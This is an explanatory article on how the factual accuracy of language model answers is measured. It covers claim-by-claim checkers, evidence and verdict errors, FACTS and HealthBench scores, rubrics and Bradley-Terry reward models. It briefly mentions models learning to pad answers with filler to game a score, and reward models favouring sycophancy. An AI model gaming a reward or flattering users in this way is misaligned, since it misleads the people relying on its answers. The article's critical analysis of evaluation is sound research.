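The extracted claims may still be faithful to the answer. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misreported the answer, and another 13 made sense only in context. That study used a different extractor, but its results suggest that repeated runs differ more in how they divide the content than in what they report. Different divisions can still change the score, as the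 Curie example shows.

Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore had extracted bare song titles from a singer's biography as claims and marked them as supported. From another biography, it extracted the claim that the subject was a community leader twice and counted it both times. Two of the researchers later labelled 300 extracted claims by hand, and both judged that 24 of them weren't claims.

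An extractor can also make an answer look worse than it is. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an answer about the difficulties of navigating a rainforest mentioned that unpredictable weather can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore turned this into the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, and marked it as unsupported.

These differences partly average out over many answers. Amatya and colleagues used a SAFE-style evaluator to evaluate one model twice on the same 64 prompts, and the two scores were 1.5 points apart. A gap that size between two models on such a small test could easily be noise.

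The verdict step may be steadier, at least on average. *ElementCheck* (2026) ran its verification stage three times on the same sentences, and accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points. But *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) found that a model sometimes gave different verdicts on identical requests.

### Errors that depend on the evidence

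Changing the evidence had a much larger effect than rerunning the evaluator. Amatya and colleagues checked the claims in the biographies against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about twenty percentage points for the models that wrote long answers, for example from 35% to 14% for the untrained model. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web results supported, while the web results supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did.

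The evidence source also changed the order of the models. Two of the trained models scored slightly below the untrained one with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, and for one of them the improvement was statistically significant. A developer could reach opposite conclusions about whether that training had worked, depending on which source the evaluator used.

Neither source is clearly better. The web covers more but also contains more errors and more pages about other people with the same name. The Wikipedia check was narrow because it used only the subject's own article, and facts about a person often appear elsewhere. Min and colleagues give the example of Zamfir Arbore, who worked for the newspaper *Românul*. This fact appears in Wikipedia's article on the newspaper but not in its article on Arbore, and a human annotator wrongly marked the claim as unsupported.

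A good source doesn't help if the search misses the right passage. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a fact-checking system on 293 claims from three standard test sets. They first gave it small collections of text that human annotators had picked out as relevant, then made it search the full collections, which included some twenty million Wikipedia passages. Its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the test set. Letting the system make further searches didn't recover the loss.

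### Why an unsupported claim may still be true

It is tempting to read a precision of 55% as meaning that 45% of the claims are false. Song and colleagues' data show why this is wrong. Their annotators compared 320 claims with search results and sorted them as follows:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 3% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into one category, "unsupported", because the evidence contradicted only 9 of the 144 claims in those groups, or about 6%. Some of the other 135 were surely false too, but the search results couldn't show which.

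A true claim can end up in this category because it is too obscure for the search results to mention, or too vague to check. Other claims end up there because they make a connection that no source states. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that winning a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A search could confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory strengthened the reputation. Claims like this are more common in explanations than in biographies. The claims that Song and colleagues sampled from explanations averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's biographical facts.

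Researchers don't always distinguish unsupported claims from invented ones. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a 23.1-point rise in factual precision as a 23.1-point fall in the "hallucination rate", and so counts every unsupported claim as an invention.

### Errors in the verdict

The evaluator can also reach the wrong verdict even when it has the right evidence. In the test with small collections, Pavlíček and colleagues' system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled. For 33 of these, the model had received all the evidence it needed. It gave no definite verdict on 15 of them, and automatic consistency checks overturned its definite verdicts on the other 18.

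One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the claim was false, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. The consistency check found no passage supporting the claim, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information". The model was fairly small, at 9 billion parameters, but when Pavlíček and colleagues gave fixed sets of evidence to ten models from eight families, they again saw models decline to decide and checks overturn verdicts.

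Evaluators often seem to make such errors because they are too strict. *Peerify* (2026), which tests evaluators on claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, includes a manual analysis of 150 errors. In 55% of them, the evaluator had found the right passage but rejected the claim because the passage didn't include some fine detail from the claim, such as an exact count. In another 36%, it hadn't found the right passage.

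Evaluators can also be too lenient. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a checker that sometimes accepted outdated evidence, and that passed claims with several parts when the evidence covered only some of the parts.

Amatya and colleagues' hand-labelled sample suggests that VeriScore is wrong more often when it rejects a claim than when it accepts one. They chose the 300 claims so that VeriScore had accepted about half and rejected the rest. Two of the researchers then judged, without seeing its verdicts, whether the search results supported each claim. Where the two agreed, their judgements matched 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

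The 65% is low even though the researchers counted VeriScore's rejection of a claim as correct when they couldn't tell from the evidence whether the claim was true. For the other 35%, both researchers thought the evidence was good enough.

This suggests that VeriScore's precision figures are too low. Suppose it accepts 10 of an answer's 20 claims, for a precision of 50%. If the audit's rates applied, the evidence would support about 9.7 of the accepted claims and 3.5 of the rejected ones, for a precision of 66%. This correction is rough because the rates come from 203 claims on which the two researchers agreed, and these were probably easier than the rest. The researchers agreed on only 78% of all the claims they had both labelled.

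The audit also tested only whether VeriScore's verdicts matched the search results. The researchers weren't allowed to use their own knowledge or search for more evidence. If VeriScore accepted a false claim that the search results repeated, the audit would therefore count that verdict as correct.

### Choosing K

The last step, combining the verdicts, can change the result even though it involves no judgement about facts. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers to each type of question. In Song and colleagues' comparison of 16 models, K ranged from 11 for everyday chat requests to 32 for LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers. Because K depends on which models are compared, adding a model whose answers contain more claims can change the other models' scores.

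Amatya and colleagues recalculated the same biography scores with values of K obtained from different groups of models. The untrained model scored 0.44 with K = 5 and 0.33 with K = 29. The models that wrote long answers stayed in the same order because their answers contained similar numbers of claims.

When two answers differ more in length, the choice of K can change which one ranks higher. With K = 20, the answer with 16 of 20 claims supported scores much higher than the one with 4 of 4. With K = 5, the two tie at 0.89. With K = 4, the short answer scores higher, at 1.00 to 0.89.

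Small changes in K can also matter when models have similar scores. Only one of the trained models had a statistically significant gain in F1@K, and only after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. Adding one more run to the group raised K from 20 to 23 for biographies, and the gain was no longer significant. Amatya and colleagues kept K fixed to avoid this problem.

Another reason published F1@K scores often aren't comparable is that researchers define the terms differently. *Only Say What You Know* sets K to the median number of supported claims, not of all claims. Rajendhran and colleagues' recall formula counts every claim, supported or not, which would raise the first answer's score from 0.80 to 0.89. In *AdversaRiskQA*, Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) use K = 8 because that was the median for the one model they tested.

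Researchers also have not agreed on how to score an answer with no claims. Amatya and colleagues gave such answers a precision of zero. One of their models often replied to general questions with a single word, and its precision on those questions was 10%. Leaving out the answers without claims would have raised this to 78%.

Most of these problems are easier to spot when researchers publish the number of claims and the precision alongside F1@K.

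### Time and cost

Checking every claim takes many steps. Rajendhran and colleagues calculated that a typical answer of 14 sentences contains 23 claims. VeriScore needs 14 model calls to extract them, 23 web searches, and 23 more model calls to judge them, or 60 operations in total. This took about 100 seconds per answer, most of it spent on the model calls.

Checking each claim can also be expensive. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 answers with commercial models, or about $2.60 each, and then trained smaller open models to do the work more cheaply. Szelestey and colleagues compared six models on short factual checks but ran their SAFE-style evaluation of long answers on only one, because it was expensive and slow.

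One of the two main ways to speed up checking is to do many steps at the same time. VeriScore's original program does most steps one after another, although the verdict on one claim doesn't depend on the verdict on the next. Chen and colleagues sent all the sentences to a pool of language models together, then ran the searches in parallel, and then the verdicts. This reduced the average time per answer from 2 minutes to less than 5 seconds, fast enough to use the score as a reward during training. However, it doesn't reduce the number of claims to check, and it requires enough hardware to run many copies of the model at once.

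The other way is to do less work. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a small model, VeriFastScore, to extract and judge all the claims in a single step. It searches once per sentence instead of once per claim, and was 6.6 times faster than VeriScore. Its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 models, so it can replace VeriScore more reliably when comparing models than when grading a particular answer. Because it learned from VeriScore's output, it may have learned some of VeriScore's mistakes.

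## Where ground truth is available and what open-ended answers leave unchecked

Checking an answer claim by claim can only settle claims for which evidence exists, and whether evidence exists depends largely on what the user asked for. The table lists seven kinds of request, from easiest to hardest to check.

| Request | Example | What an evaluator can check against | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
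| Settled fact | When was Marie Curie born? | A reference answer | Almost nothing |
| Supplied document | Summarise this lease | The document | Which points matter |
| Fact found by search | Which of these two obscure films came out first? | A reference answer or web pages | Which pages to trust |
| Expert synthesis | Do smaller classes help pupils learn? | The research literature | How to weigh conflicting studies |
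| Advice | Should I fix my mortgage rate? | The facts behind the advice | Whether it suits this person |
| Contested question | Should voting be compulsory? | The facts each side relies on | Which side is right |
| Creative work | Write a poem about a goldfish | Instructions such as length | Nearly everything else |

Many answers mix claims that an evaluator can look up with claims the evaluator can't check in the same way. A reply about mortgages, for example, may quote current interest rates and then recommend a mortgage.

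### Memory, search and supplied documents

Google researchers have built tests for the first three kinds of request. *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes four tests, the fourth of which covers questions about images. The researchers publish some of the questions and keep the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test.

FACTS Parametric tests memory with 2,104 short questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The researchers started with questions that interested many users, picked the less common topics, and kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed. Three annotators then checked each answer on the web, and a Wikipedia page had to confirm it. If the annotators found evidence both for and against an answer, they marked it as inaccurate, and the researchers removed the question unless a simple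 correction could fix it. The test has clear ground truth partly because its designers removed the disputed questions.

FACTS Search has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps to answer, such as which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. Every model uses the same search engine. The researchers kept a question only if three raters agreed that its answer was correct, unique, and unlikely to change within five years.

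In both tests, an LLM judge compares the reply with a reference answer, much as in SimpleQA. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judges the memory test, in which Google's own models came first and second. The researchers compared Gemini's grades with those of a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the ranking was the same with either set of grades.

FACTS Grounding has no reference answers. Each prompt contains a document of up to about 24,000 words, a request that needs a long reply, and an instruction to use only the document. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each pass the reply only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates, after a deduction for replies that don't properly address the request. Using judges from two companies should reduce the effect of a model's tendency to rate its own writing higher.

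These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Memory | Search | Document | Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 52.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 51.3 |

Newer models have overtaken these 2025 models, but the pattern is still informative. The averages for o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus are less than a point apart, but o3 is 26 points ahead on memory and Claude is 26 points ahead on documents, so someone choosing a model to summarise contracts would learn little from the average.

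The document scores are also less exact than they look because the judges make many mistakes. The researchers tested them on 320 replies that people had rated. The published rates imply that people considered 252 of these replies fully grounded in the document and 68 not. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the 68 bad replies and failed 42 of the 252 good ones. GPT-5 was stricter, passing 22 of the bad replies but failing 69 of the good ones. Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 76% of the replies and GPT-5 on 72%. A judge that passed every reply would have agreed on 79% without catching any errors. To avoid rewarding that kind of leniency, the researchers chose judges using a measure that gives equal weight to good and bad replies.

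If the judges made mistakes at the same rates on every model's replies, a model that never strayed from the document would score only about 78%, and a true difference of 20 points between two models would show up as about 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% may therefore be closer to the practical maximum than it seems, and small differences in score could reflect larger true differences between models.

### Why agreement with a document isn't truth

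A grounding check would pass a summary that repeated the Great Wall myth from one of the old Chinese textbooks. It should also fail a reply that corrected the myth, because nothing in the textbook supports the correction.

That is the right result for some purposes. A lawyer who asks about a contract wants to know what it says, even if it contains a mistake. But a grounding score measures only faithfulness to a source, so an answer that repeats the source's errors can still score well.

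The same problem arises when an assistant chooses its own sources and an evaluator checks each claim against the cited page. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, object that this method treats support from one text as scientific consensus. The cited paper may be outdated or disputed, or the assistant may have picked it because it agreed with the claim. The method also skips claims without a citation, which in a research report are often the conclusions drawn from several papers.

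### Fact-checking answers to ChatGPT users

Benchmark designers can choose questions with checkable answers, but users ask whatever they like. OpenAI therefore also checks its models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, as described in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (A system card is a report on safety tests that a developer publishes with a new model.) An LLM grader with web access looks for factual errors in each answer. OpenAI reports the share of claims that contain an error and the share of answers that contain at least one major error.

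When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI published these results for models that could browse the web:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column helps show whether a model made fewer mistakes simply by saying less. Based on these figures, gpt-5-thinking made roughly one wrong claim in every three answers, while o3 made slightly more than one per answer. But gpt-5-thinking also gave 6% fewer correct claims than o3, a small loss for such a large drop in errors. The faster gpt-5-main gave 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o, so brevity may explain more of its improvement.

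The grader has no reference answers and must find its own evidence, so it can make the same retrieval and verdict errors as other claim-by-claim evaluators. In its descriptions of these tests for GPT-5.2 and later models, OpenAI does not report how often the grader agrees with people. Without that figure, the difference between 4.5% and 12.7% is more trustworthy than either number, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient would probably misjudge both models in the same direction.

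By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking had an error rate below 1% when it could browse, in each of five areas OpenAI examined, including law, personal and business finance, and current events. When error rates are this low, many of the reported errors could be the grader's own mistakes, and a sample of ordinary conversations reveals little about where a model still goes wrong.

OpenAI has since published results on harder material in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. The company combines the two kinds of score by using users' complaints to select the questions and a fact-check to grade the model's answers.

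On these conversations, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to the new model making more claims per answer. For example, if each answer had 10 claims and each claim had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 65% of answers would contain an error. If the error rate per claim fell by 23%, to 7.7%, but answers grew to 12 claims, 62% would still contain one.

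OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also measures whether the new model repeats the specific error the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantial improvements over Sol on both measures, especially when the model spends little time reasoning.

Flagged conversations are good for finding real weaknesses, but they are a biased sample in at least three ways:

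- Users flag only the errors they notice. Someone who believed the warm answer about the Great Wall wouldn't complain about it, so this kind of error is likely to be missing.
- Some flags are probably mistaken. A user who believes the myth could flag the short, correct answer, and OpenAI doesn't describe how it handles such cases.
- The selection favours new models. Every conversation is in the set because an earlier model appeared to fail on it. That model might do better on a second attempt, and a new model won't share all its weaknesses, so some improvement would appear even if the new model were no more accurate in general.

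OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. These rates can't be compared with the 4.5% from 2025.

Even published error rates can change. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI first gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch announcement, changed it to 2% within hours, and later restored the original figure. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. Astra's lead over Sol was between seven and eight points in both versions, so the conclusion that it makes fewer errors holds whichever version is right, but its own error rate is about twice as high in one as in the other. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that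 the system card gave hardly any detail about the test, not even the number of items in it.

### When experts get the labels wrong

Some AI assistants now write long research reports that draw on dozens of papers. Huang and colleagues tested how well specialists can establish ground truth for such reports. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory, and each specialist proposed six research questions on subjects they had published on. AI systems then wrote reports on these questions. Each specialist chose the three reports they felt surest about and labelled about 40 sentences in each as supported, inconclusive or contradicted.

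About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests for which Huang and colleagues already knew the correct label. In most of these, the researchers had planted an error in a genuine sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or by stretching a finding beyond what the study covered. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the test sentences correctly, even though they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

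The specialists' 39% error rate may not apply to ordinary sentences, because 120 of the 143 test sentences contained planted errors. Someone who rejected every sentence would have scored 84%. Among the sentences without planted errors, only 27% were unsupported. If the specialists' main weakness was accepting plausible mistakes, they would do better on a typical report. But a benchmark of this kind needs labels that identify plausible mistakes.

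To correct the labels, Huang and colleagues ran an AI fact-checker on the same sentences. Where its verdict differed from a specialist's label, the checker had to provide evidence. The specialist compared this evidence with the existing reasoning and changed the label only if the new case was stronger. Huang and colleagues repeated the process twice with better checkers. Accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first round, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

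The specialists did not accept every AI verdict. In the first round, they corrected a wrong label after seeing a correct AI verdict on 22.4% of the test sentences, and rejected a wrong AI verdict on 13.3%. They changed a correct label to a wrong one after seeing the AI's verdict on only 2.8%. On another 11.2%, the specialist and the AI were both wrong and the label stayed wrong, because a review prompted by disagreement can't be expected to find errors they share.

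The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 sentences. About two thirds of the experts' time on the main test set went into the first labelling, so the three rounds of corrections together took less time.

Ordinary fact-checkers do badly on this material. When Huang and colleagues ran several of them with the same underlying model, VeriScore matched the corrected labels on 52.5% of sentences and SAFE on 55.9%. VeriScore labelled only 37% of the supported sentences as supported. It relies on short extracts from search results, while the evidence for a research claim may be spread across a whole paper. Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, searches for relevant documents and then runs follow-up queries on each one. It reached 83.4% and cost $1.16 per sentence.

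That comparison probably favours DeepFact-Eval somewhat, because two of the three checkers that had proposed corrections to the labels were versions of it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated corrections could adapt a benchmark to the tendencies of the systems involved, and they plan a fresh expert review whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. They also tested DeepFact-Eval on SciFact, an existing set of scientific claims, where it matched 84.6% of the labels. After examining the disagreements, they raised their estimate of its accuracy to 94.7%, but the estimate could not have fallen because they re-examined only those cases.

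For questions like these, ground truth is the best-supported verdict so far, and later evidence may overturn it.

### How an answer with no false claims can still fail

Even if every verdict is right, a fact-check can give a perfect score to a poor answer, for example one that omits something important. Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a headache. The assistant replies that ibuprofen relieves headaches and that pharmacies sell it without a prescription. Both claims are true, but the answer doesn't mention that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

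To detect omissions, an evaluator needs a list of what the answer should contain, because checking the claims in the answer won't show what is missing. For the FACTS image test, annotators wrote such a list for each question and marked the essential facts. An LLM judge separately checks whether the answer covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. An answer has to pass both checks.

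In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (67.7% of answers against 59.9%) but avoided contradictions less often (58.8% against 64.7%). The models are nearly level when answers must pass both checks, at 46.9% for Gemini and 44.1% for GPT-5, although a check for errors alone would put GPT-5 clearly ahead.

Answers can also contain too much. If someone asks when a library opens, the assistant might add that the building dates from 1905 and once housed a bank. These additions may be supported, but they are filler claims because they don't address the question. Evaluators such as VeriScore give supported filler claims full credit.

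Amatya and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They had a language model label which supported claims were relevant to the prompt, and recalculated the scores without the filler. Among the models that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general fact-seeking requests. The ranking changed too. On the general requests, one of the trained models had the highest precision before the filtering, at 62.4%, just above the untrained model's 61.8%. Afterwards it had 47.1% and the untrained model 49.1%. (Training a model on a score that counts filler as success creates a further problem, because the model can learn to produce more of it.)

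These drops are upper bounds, because the language model called too many claims irrelevant. In the audit of 300 claims, when the two human annotators agreed on a claim, they supported 99% of the model's decisions to keep one but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. If those rates held for all the answers, the true drops would be roughly half as large. That estimate also depends on what counts as relevant, since a biographer might want to know where a singer's brother went to school, while most readers wouldn't.

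An assistant can also avoid false claims by answering vaguely. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives the example of a request to summarise the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report fully supports this, but the user learns nothing from it. FACTS Grounding therefore has its judges decide whether each reply sufficiently addresses the request, and counts it as inaccurate if it doesn't. This is sensible, but deciding what is sufficient is much closer to rating helpfulness than to checking facts.

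True statements can also mislead. If a user asks whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and the assistant replies only that astronauts have photographed it from space, the user will probably conclude that the answer is yes. The reply is true, but the astronauts took their pictures from low orbit. An evaluator that checks each claim in isolation would miss the false implication.

Advice is harder still to check, because a recommendation can be bad even when all the facts behind it are right. An assistant might correctly explain that shares have usually earned more than savings accounts over long periods, and then suggest that the user invest next month's rent in them. VeriScore, which leaves out advice, would check the explanation but not the suggestion, which is the part that could harm the user.

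On contested questions, an answer can be accurate but one-sided. Suppose a user asks whether voting should be compulsory, and the assistant lists five facts about higher turnout in countries that require it. A fact-check would find no errors, but the user would see no argument from the other side. DebateQA, a 2024 set of debatable questions, pairs each question with several partial answers written from different points of view. It scores answers on how well they cover these perspectives and whether they acknowledge that people disagree.

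These measures score answers for balance, so no one has to decide which view is right. But someone still has to decide which questions are open and which views are worth including. For example, an answer that presented the Great Wall myth as one of two respectable positions would be worse than one that called it false.

### Rubrics written by experts

The main remedy for these gaps is a rubric, a list of criteria for what a good answer to a particular question should and shouldn't contain. Experts write the criteria, and an LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each one. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations between chatbots and either members of the public or health professionals.

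A rubric for the headache question might award points for warning about bleeding and suggesting a safer painkiller, and deduct points for recommending ibuprofen. It would catch both the omission and the bad advice. The judge wouldn't have to know about drug interactions, because the physician who wrote the rubric would have supplied that knowledge.

A rubric combines facts with its author's preferences. It is a fact that ibuprofen and warfarin are a risky combination, but the author chooses how many points the warning is worth compared with asking how bad the headache is or using plain language. The same is true of the simpler lists in the FACTS image test. One question asks for a detailed description of a mural of letters. The annotator marked the colours of the letters as essential and the artist's name as non-essential, but a user who wanted to find more of the artist's work would reverse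 that.

Rubrics can also favour long answers, because an answer that mentions more things has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI now adjusts HealthBench scores for this. It ran several of its models at different settings for length and estimated how much extra text raises the score. For the main version of the test, it subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The table combines figures from OpenAI's July 2026 system card and OpenAI's September 2026 one:

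| Model | Score before adjustment | Average length (characters) | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest score before the adjustment and the lowest after it, while Astra goes from second-last to first. The starting point of 2,000 characters doesn't affect this ranking, since changing it would move every score by the same amount. The size of the penalty does affect it, and GPT-5.1 would stay ahead of GPT-5.2 with any penalty below about 1.1 points per 500 characters.

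Medical facts can't determine the right penalty for length, because a patient who wants a quick answer and one who wants every detail would reasonably prefer different penalties. OpenAI's estimate removes the average advantage its models gain from writing more, but some of the extra text in a particular answer may be useful.

The judge can also misapply the criteria. In the FACTS image test, when the judge decided that an answer didn't cover the essential facts, human annotators agreed only 65% of the time. OpenAI says that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, beyond which differences in score no longer reliably reflect differences in quality. The best adjusted score in the table is 58.3 out of 100, so much of the remaining 42 points may not be room for improvement. OpenAI recommends a newer version, HealthBench Professional, on which Astra scored 64.7 and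 GPT-5.5 scored 51.8.

Rubrics still differ from user ratings because the people who write them decide what matters for a question in general. A friendly tone or confident manner therefore shouldn't earn points unless a criterion calls for it. A user who presses thumbs-up decides what matters after reading the answer, and may be responding to its tone or manner.

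## How helpfulness ratings become a reward-model score

The ratings used to train a reward model come from users of a developer's apps, visitors to public voting sites, and people the developer pays to compare answers. These raters know different things and work under different conditions, which affects what the score can mean.

### Who gives the ratings

| | Thumbs in an app | Votes on a public site | Paid comparisons |
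|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates | The person who asked | The person who asked | A contractor |
| What they see | One answer | Two answers, with the models' names hidden | Two or more answers |
| Do they know what the answer is for? | Yes | Yes, unless they are only testing the models | They guess from the question |
| Instructions | None | None | Written guidelines |
| Time | Often seconds | As long as they like | Often limited by a timer |

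Very few users press the rating buttons. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions from a large Chinese assistant. In the same sessions, users repeated a question 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times. Some of these users were surely dissatisfied too, but a repeated question is harder to interpret than a click. Hong and colleagues describe a dislike as an immediate reaction rather than a considered verdict, and users aren't asked to check facts before clicking.

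A button also can't record a mixed verdict. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) quotes a user who wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which is praise and a complaint at once. But only 5 of the 443 labelled messages were mixed in this way.

The best-known voting site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a question, read two anonymous answers and vote for one or, as Lambert notes, declare a tie. Visitors who know the subject well can catch errors, but those who ask out of curiosity are in the same position as the user who wondered about the Great Wall.

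Paid annotators work from guidelines. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that they ranked between four and nine answers to each question. Other people had written most of the questions. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors were supposed to consider truthfulness, but when goals conflicted, they put helpfulness first in the labels used for training. In the final evaluation, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model was therefore trained on labels that reflected different priorities from those in the final evaluation.

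Annotators may have little time to check facts. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report that people rating Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had only three minutes per task. Their guidelines for some tasks said "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." A later Guardian report, reposted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a Gemini rater who did have to check facts. Her time limit for answers of about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google told contractors to stop skipping questions outside their expertise.

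These reports may not describe how Google trains reward models. In a reply quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, the company said that such ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

User feedback and annotator feedback have different weaknesses and should be treated separately. Users know what they wanted, but they choose when to rate an answer, and those who do may not be typical. They may also have a stake in the answer. Someone who writes "I'm sure you can see the Great Wall from the Moon" may enjoy being told they are right, while an annotator has less reason to care. Lambert mentions an open question about whether the person who writes a question should also judge the answers, given the risk of rewarding sycophancy. Annotators rate everything they are given and can follow a rule such as "prefer the accurate answer", but they have to guess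 what the user wanted.

If a developer pools ratings from users with ratings from annotators who follow guidelines, "preferred" means in some of the data that the answer pleased the person who asked, and in the rest that it best fitted the guidelines, but the reward model still gives each answer a single score.

### From a choice to a number

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

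P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The chance that answer A wins against answer B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores, r(A) − r(B). With equal scores, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. The higher-scoring answer's chance is about 73% with a gap of 1, about 88% with a gap of 2, and about 95% with a gap of 3.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. During training it scores both answers in a pair, and the training procedure adjusts it to reduce this loss:

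loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model currently gives the warm Great Wall answer a score of 1.4 and the short one 0.4. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater will choose the warm answer is 73%. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the rater chooses the warm answer, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if the rater chooses the short one. Training then changes the scores in proportion to how unexpected the choice was. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.27 if the rater chose the warm answer, which widens the gap, and 0.73 if the rater chose the short one, which narrows it.

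These forces balance when the warm answer wins 73 times out of 100, because 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73. The gap therefore stops changing when the predicted share of wins matches the actual share. Developers often collect only one judgement per pair, so the model has to learn the 73% win rate from many similar pairs.

The formula also requires all the answers to a question to fit on one scale. If A scores 1 point above B, and B scores 1 point above C, then the formula predicts that raters will prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real raters may not be that consistent. They might prefer A to B for its detail, B to C for its tone, and C to A because it is shorter.

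Annotators often record how much better one answer is than the other, for example on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training the reward model, so a narrow preference can count as much as a strong one.

A single thumbs-up doesn't fit the formula, because there is no second answer whose score can be subtracted. Developers can instead train a model to predict the click, as Meta has done with users' reactions. Hong and colleagues trained one on about 17,000 liked or disliked answers and tested it on 2,000 others, half liked and half disliked. It predicted 77.2% of the clicks correctly. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 26 general-purpose models, scored 75.3% without being trained on the clicks, but correctly classified only 61.5% of the disliked answers.

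### What the score means

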